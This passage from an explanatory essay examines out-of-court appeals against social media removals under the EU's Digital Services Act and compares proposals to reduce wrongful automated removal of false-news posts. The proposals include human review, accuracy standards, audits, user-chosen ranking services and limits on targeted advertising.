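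The higher rate does not show that moderation got worse, because the Centre had recently begun to accept disputes about fraud. According to Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud*, the Centre found violations in 86% of more than 1,000 suspected scams that platforms had left up. Those cases would have raised the average even if nothing else had changed.

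The overturn rate across all dispute bodies was 52% in the first half of 2025. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) treats this as evidence that platforms wrongly reject some internal appeals, and that their own reversals therefore understate their mistakes. This conclusion is plausible, but some users may have gone to a dispute body without first appealing to the platform, and people tend to bring their strongest cases.

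Platforms often do not carry out decisions that go against them. By the end of August 2025, Meta had carried out about half of the overturn decisions it had responded to, or around 100 cases, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. TikTok had responded in 20 cases and accepted the decision in half of them. The Centre later sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in disputes brought by three civil society groups, mostly about hate speech, but knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. The Centre also found that a video of a newsreader, altered with AI to mislead viewers about the war in Ukraine, broke TikTok's rules, but the video was still online in mid-April 2026.

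Platforms also withhold material the Centre needs. The Centre asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content in the year to September 2026 and received two. A default decision in the nurse's favour would give the platform no new reason to believe her, because nobody would have examined her claim.

Platforms bear the costs whether they win or lose, which may create another problem. Sullivan and colleagues argue that the fees reward bodies for handling many disputes rather than for deciding them well. A body might also favour users to attract more of them. The Centre's record on misinformation shows little sign of this, but Sullivan and colleagues are right to call for proper research.

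An external study for the Commission, published in November 2026, found that the out-of-court dispute settlement system works but is still developing. The Commission's summary, *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, lists problems in five areas: fees, which platform decisions are eligible, how platforms share case information, whether they tell users about the settlement bodies, and whether they carry out the bodies' decisions.

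The nurse can also sue the platform, which would have to obey a court's order. But a lawsuit usually costs far more than a free complaint, and few people would start one over a single post.

### Few appeals and late answers

Most people whose posts are removed never reach any of these bodies. In the spring of 2020, YouTube users appealed against fewer than 3% of removals. Users in the EU appealed against about 28% of TikTok's misinformation removals in late 2025, a much higher share that still left most unchallenged. In the earlier example of 10 million posts, the stricter threshold wrongly flagged 49,500. Even if every appeal succeeded, an appeal rate of 28% would restore only 13,860 of them and leave 35,640 down.

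Far fewer people go on to a dispute body. If the 165 million appeals came in evenly over two years, about 29 million failed in each half-year. The bodies reviewed about 1,800 disputes in the first half of 2025, roughly one for every 16,000 failed appeals. Some users do not know that the bodies exist, and Appeals Centre Europe complains that platforms have made no progress in telling them. It also says that TikTok expected to improve its information by the end of 2025 but did not answer a follow-up letter.

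Even a successful appeal usually comes too late for news, since posts on X can get half of their early reposts within about six hours. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to reach a decision in the year to March 2026, and has since shortened its average by two weeks. A Czech photographer who complained in December 2025 about the removal of an artistic nude got the picture back in March, when it had probably lost little of its value. But restoring the nurse's warning even the next morning would have been too late to help the patients who had gone to her hospital that night.

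The right to appeal does more to justify removing some posts than others. If a platform wrongly removes a true claim about a vaccine ingredient, restoring it after an appeal can undo much of the harm, because the claim will matter just as much next month. An urgent warning may be out of date by the time it is restored, so the possibility of a later appeal is a weak reason to let software delete one before a person has read it.

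## How proposals for rights-respecting moderation would limit over-removal

Because appeals often come too late for urgent posts, most proposals also try to prevent wrongful removals. Some would stop software from making certain decisions alone. Others would require the software to be accurate before companies use it, open it to outside scrutiny, or weaken the largest platforms' control over what people see. Most of these changes would leave some false news online for longer.

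### Leaving the decision to people

In *A Treatment for Viral Deception?* (2022), the human rights lawyer Julia Haas argues against unwarranted automation of decisions about disinformation. Whether a post is disinformation depends on its context, including the speaker's motive, and software judges context poorly. A company that lets software decide anyway fails in its responsibility to respect human rights, and a government that allows this fails in its duty to protect them. Governments would also breach that duty by ignoring disinformation, so Haas wants them to regulate how companies make decisions rather than what users say.

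Current models judge context much better than those of 2022, which weakens the argument. Haas expected better technology to remove some limits but thought others were inherent in automation, and software still cannot check the nurse's storeroom. Much also depends on which uses of automation count as warranted. Haas considers software well suited to recognising copies of known material, and less prone to error at detecting bots than falsehoods.

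EFF took a similar position in eight recommendations published in July 2026. Under these, software could flag posts and put the most urgent first, while people would interpret context, handle sensitive cases and decide appeals. EFF also said lawmakers should not require automated moderation, either explicitly or in effect. A three-hour deadline, for example, can force a platform to use software even if the law does not mention it.

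The earlier example of 10 million posts illustrates the trade-off. At the stricter threshold, software flagged 60,000 false posts and 49,500 others. Suppose people review every flagged post before removal, clear 80% of the posts that are not false, and mistakenly clear 10% of the false ones. Wrongful removals fall from 49,500 to 9,900, but 6,000 more false posts stay up. At ten minutes a post, the review takes about 18,000 hours, and the other 54,000 false posts keep circulating until reviewers reach them.

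Platforms can object that they could never hire enough reviewers, and that a hurried reviewer may judge worse than a good model. According to Haas, Facebook has said that it removes a post automatically when the software's score suggests it would decide more accurately than a person. That test is reasonable, but its result depends on which reviewer the software is compared with. Software can much more easily outperform a moderator who has half a minute and a translation tool than one who speaks the poster's language and has time to read the relevant fact-check. When YouTube let software remove videos without human review in 2020, the share of appeals that succeeded doubled, though software has improved since.

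A narrower, less expensive rule would let software keep removing spam and malware but allow only a person to delete disputed factual claims. Software could still label those claims or send them for review. TikTok says it already removes videos automatically only when a violation is clear-cut. The DSA requires human involvement in appeals but allows platforms to let software make the first decision.

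### How accurate the software should be

The Santa Clara Principles, which human rights groups and academics first issued in 2018 and expanded in 2021, would let companies use automated processes to find or remove posts only when they have "sufficiently high confidence" in the quality and accuracy of those processes. This applies even if a person reviews the results, so a company could not justify using a poor classifier by adding a reviewer.

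The Principles set no numerical threshold for certainty. It cannot be 100%, because perfectly accurate moderation is "intrinsically impossible", as the scholar Rachel Griffin wrote in a passage quoted by EFF. It may be better to use the earlier formula for choosing between errors, which ties the required certainty to the harm a mistake would do. The threshold is 80% if a wrongful removal does four times as much harm as a rightful one prevents, and 95% if it does 19 times as much. A company should therefore require more certainty to remove an urgent warning than to remove an old rumour about a celebrity.

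A company could meet such a standard on average and still remove posts it should leave up. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts. The software gives 900 of them high confidence scores, and 97% of those break the rule. It gives the other 100 much lower scores, and only half of those break it. Overall precision is about 92%, which is close to what Meta reports and well above a standard of 80%, but precision for the 100 low-scoring posts is far below that standard. Leaving those 100 up would keep 50 legitimate posts online, along with 50 that break the rule. The standard should therefore apply to the removals with the lowest confidence scores, as well as to the average.

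A strict standard can leave a lot of false news online. In the example of 10 million posts, the stricter threshold had a precision of only about 55%. If the company raised the threshold until the software flagged 30,000 false posts and about 1,600 others, precision would rise to 95%. Wrongful removals would fall by nearly 48,000, but the number of false posts left up would rise from 40,000 to 70,000. The company could partly offset this by labelling the posts it no longer removes, or by using a better model.

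A company also needs evidence to have "confidence" in its removals. To be 95% sure that no more than one removal in 20 is wrong, it would have to check at least 59 removals chosen at random and find no mistakes. For no more than one in 100, it would have to check 299 and find none. It would need a separate sample for each language. The Principles ask companies to publish accuracy rates over time for different languages and kinds of content.

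This creates a dilemma for speakers of languages that the software handles badly. If the company switches the software off in Kiswahili, it removes fewer legitimate Kiswahili posts but leaves up more false ones. Haas warns that neglecting some regions can also lead to serious violations of rights. The Principles partly address this problem by recommending that companies use moderators who know the language and local context, and disclose how many moderators work in each language. A company could publish those figures and still decide that more moderators would cost too much.

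Critics can fairly say that a company that judges its own confidence will usually find it high enough. The Santa Clara Principles are voluntary, and their drafters say they did not design them as "a template for regulation". Twelve large companies, including Apple, Google and Meta, have endorsed them, but a report on the consultation for the second edition found that only Reddit had fully implemented the first, and that Facebook, YouTube and Twitter fell well short. The second edition is more demanding. Meta's recent precision figures are a step towards meeting it, but they are only averages for whole platforms.

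The Principles treat demotion more carefully than most proposals do. They count it as an enforcement action, so a company should tell the author and explain how to appeal. But this applies only when the company demotes a post for breaking a rule. If a system ranks the nurse's post low because it predicts that few people will click on it, that isn't enforcement, and the company doesn't have to notify her. A company could therefore hide demotions by describing them as ordinary ranking.

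### Outside scrutiny

In a 2018 report to the United Nations General Assembly, Kaye explained why companies may not notice their own mistakes. Companies face few consequences for removing too much, so their systems tend to default to removal, and human reviewers tend to defer to the automated decision. He gave the example of DeepText, an Instagram tool that treated "Mexican" as a slur because its data associated the word with "illegal". An auditor could find this kind of fault by testing sentences that differ only in the nationality they mention.

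Kaye wanted governments to require independent audits and records that let an auditor trace what a system did. According to ARTICLE 19's *Watching the watchmen* (2021), he also asked companies to state where they use AI and to publish removal data and case studies. UNESCO's 2023 guidelines on digital platforms list human rights due diligence as the first duty of companies. Council of Europe bodies have called for impact assessments that also cover democracy and the rule of law.

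In October 2025, the free-expression experts of the four organisations behind the 2017 declaration on "fake news" made such scrutiny their main demand. The OSCE's *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom* identifies over-removal as a risk of AI moderation. It calls on governments to make due diligence compulsory at every stage of a system's life, and on companies to publish the results and let independent outsiders examine them. Companies should promptly reduce any harm to free expression that an assessment finds.

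The declaration also calls for a specific time limit on appeals, which the DSA does not set. *Social Media When Elections Are Close* (McSherry, 2026) reports that on 17 October 2026, during a big push for early voting in the United States, Meta suspended a major political Instagram account for hours and later blamed "mistakes". A one-week deadline would not have helped that account, whether a person or a program made the error. The Santa Clara Principles suggest faster appeals for urgent material, such as political posts during an election. The declaration is less strict about who decides appeals. It calls for human oversight only when a case needs more analysis of context, although most disputes about false news would qualify.

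Assessments can easily become a formality. Facebook published one on Myanmar in 2018 after enormous public pressure, and later others on Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Cambodia. Haas found that companies often kept their findings private, and that it was often unclear whether the assessments had changed anything. She proposes that companies repeat them as systems change, and that a company should not use a tool if it cannot reduce the risk enough. Under that rule, a company whose software kept mistaking true reports of shortages for rumours would have to stop using it to remove posts about shortages, even if it performed well on vaccine claims.

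Companies also object that disclosure would help people evade their systems and would expose users' private data. Haas proposes giving different groups different access. The public could see summaries and error rates, a post's author could see the reasons for a decision, and approved researchers and regulators could see more. This meets most of the objection, since an auditor can test a classifier without publishing its thresholds.

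The EU has gone furthest towards adopting this approach. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess their risks yearly, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data, though platforms' reports have been inconsistent. Audits need not lead platforms to leave false news up, as long as auditors count false posts that platforms missed as well as posts they wrongly removed.

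### Limits on government pressure

The Santa Clara Principles would apply similar scrutiny to governments. If a health ministry flagged the nurse's post, the platform would have to tell her which ministry had flagged it, unless the law forbade it. The platform would also publish how many government requests it received and obeyed, and whether each request relied on the law or on the platform's own rules. The Principles also call on governments to publish their requests, which would let outsiders compare the two sets of figures.

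ARTICLE 19 would limit what regulators can demand of platforms. It opposes very short deadlines, general monitoring and numerical targets for removal. If a law required platforms to remove 90% of reported posts, a platform could improve its figures by widening its rules until most reported posts broke them. Under ARTICLE 19's proposal, regulators would instead have to check whether platforms remove too much, and could not punish a platform for leaving lawful posts online. The drawback is that regulators could not make platforms remove false claims that are harmful but legal, which include most false news.

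ARTICLE 19 doubts that governments should create such regulators, because they give the state another way to control speech, and insists that any regulator be independent of political and commercial interests. That requirement would do little in a country where the government appoints loyal judges and regulators. A regulator that is actually independent and looks for over-removal would at least balance the usual pressure to remove more.

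### Giving users a choice of ranking service

Even a well-audited platform can hide a true post from most of its users. ARTICLE 19 would therefore require large platforms to separate hosting posts from curation, which means ranking and recommending them. A new Facebook user would choose who arranges her feed, which could be Facebook, a newspaper, a charity or another company. If Facebook demoted the nurse's warning, a service run by local journalists could still put it at the top.

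The plan would help with demotion more than with removal, because no ranking service can show a post that Facebook has deleted. Its effect would also depend on how many people switch from Facebook's own ranking. If 95% keep it, the other services can show the warning to at most 5% of users.

Some users would choose a service that shows them false news, and Haas accepts that people may deliberately pick a narrow range of views. ARTICLE 19 is prepared to take that risk because no single company would then decide what everyone sees. Outside services might also collect personal data, so the plan would need strong privacy rules. The plan would make informal government pressure less effective, because an official who persuaded Facebook to suppress a story would have to persuade its competitors too.

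Bluesky, a much smaller network, already lets users choose feeds and labelling services that other people run. The DSA requires only that the largest platforms offer at least one version of their recommendations not based on profiling, which is close to the minimum ARTICLE 19 asked for. Forcing the large platforms to open their feeds would require new laws, which the United States could resist. In June 2026 Khan criticised American efforts to influence how other countries regulate AI and technology companies, according to the Pakistani newspaper The News.

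### Social media councils and advertising

ARTICLE 19 also supports social media councils, the independent bodies that Kaye recommended. A council could hear complaints about several companies and apply a shared charter of users' rights. It could find that a platform's policy is itself too restrictive, whereas the dispute bodies under the DSA mainly check whether the platform followed its policy.

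A council would be too slow to save the nurse's post and could hear only a tiny share of complaints. It would help mainly through general rulings, because one decision against a ban on contradicting a health ministry could protect thousands of later posts. The Oversight Board has shown that a company will sometimes follow such advice, but the board covers only Meta's platforms. A council could also recommend stricter rules, so it could either increase or reduce the amount of false news.

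Haas thinks procedural safeguards will fall short as long as platforms earn their money from targeted advertising. The more time users spend on a platform, the more advertisements it can sell and the more it learns about them, so it has a reason to promote shocking posts, including false ones. Limiting the use of personal data for advertising would weaken that incentive. If less false news spread, platforms might have less reason to use aggressive filters.

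This last step is speculative. An advertiser that places ads by topic, without using personal data, still pays more for a large audience, so shocking posts would remain profitable. ARTICLE 19 also cites research suggesting that claims about disinformation's harm to democracy are highly speculative. But limits on tracking protect privacy whether or not they reduce false news, and they do not require a platform to remove any posts.

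The EU has adopted part of this idea. The DSA bans advertising targeted using sensitive data, such as people's health or political opinions. Separate EU rules on political advertising took effect in October 2025, and Meta and Google responded by refusing all political advertisements in the EU. Rules about how advertisers reach people thus led companies to exclude lawful speech, although the rules did not require it.

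### The proposals compared

| Proposal | False positives | Hidden demotion | Weak performance in some languages | State pressure | False news left up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People decide removals | Fewer, if reviewers have enough time | Little effect, since ranking stays automated | Helps if reviewers know the language | Helps if laws cannot force automation | More, while posts wait for review |
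| Accuracy before use | Fewer, if the standard covers the least certain removals | Requires notice when a rule was the reason | Reveals the problem but may only switch the software off | No direct effect | More, especially in those languages |
| Audits and disclosure | Can find repeated mistakes | Auditors could measure it | Can find the worst-served languages | Exposes requests that someone recorded | Depends on how the company responds |
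| Limits on regulators | Less incentive to remove lawful posts | Little effect | Little effect | Rules out targets and very short deadlines | More legal falsehoods |
| Choice of ranking service | No effect on deleted posts | Other services can show the post | Local services could help | Officials must persuade more companies | More for users who choose a lax service |
| Social media councils | Can correct rules that are too broad | Little effect without disclosure | Depends on the members' knowledge | Can support a company that refuses a request | Depends on the rulings |
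| Less targeted advertising | Little direct effect | Little effect | No direct effect | No direct effect | Possibly less |

None of these proposals settles how a platform should treat an urgent claim that nobody can yet check, such as the nurse's. The platform needs a rule that applies until the facts are known, including whether it must have evidence against her claim before it hides her post.

Nobody has agreed on an acceptable error rate or on who should pay to reach it in languages with few users. The Joint Declaration asks governments to fund AI models for minority languages, which could help in time. Until better models exist, a company can reduce wrongful removals in those languages only by hiring more reviewers or leaving more false news up.

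Readers would gain very little from these proposals. The Santa Clara Principles would have platforms leave a notice where a removed post used to be, so a patient who followed a link to a nurse's warning would learn that it had been removed. The patient still could not appeal the removal, and readers would get no notice when a platform demoted a post instead of removing it.

Disclosure rules also fail when both the government and the company want secrecy, for example if a minister telephones an executive and neither records the call. An auditor might notice that removals of posts about oxygen doubled overnight, but would still have to find out who requested them.
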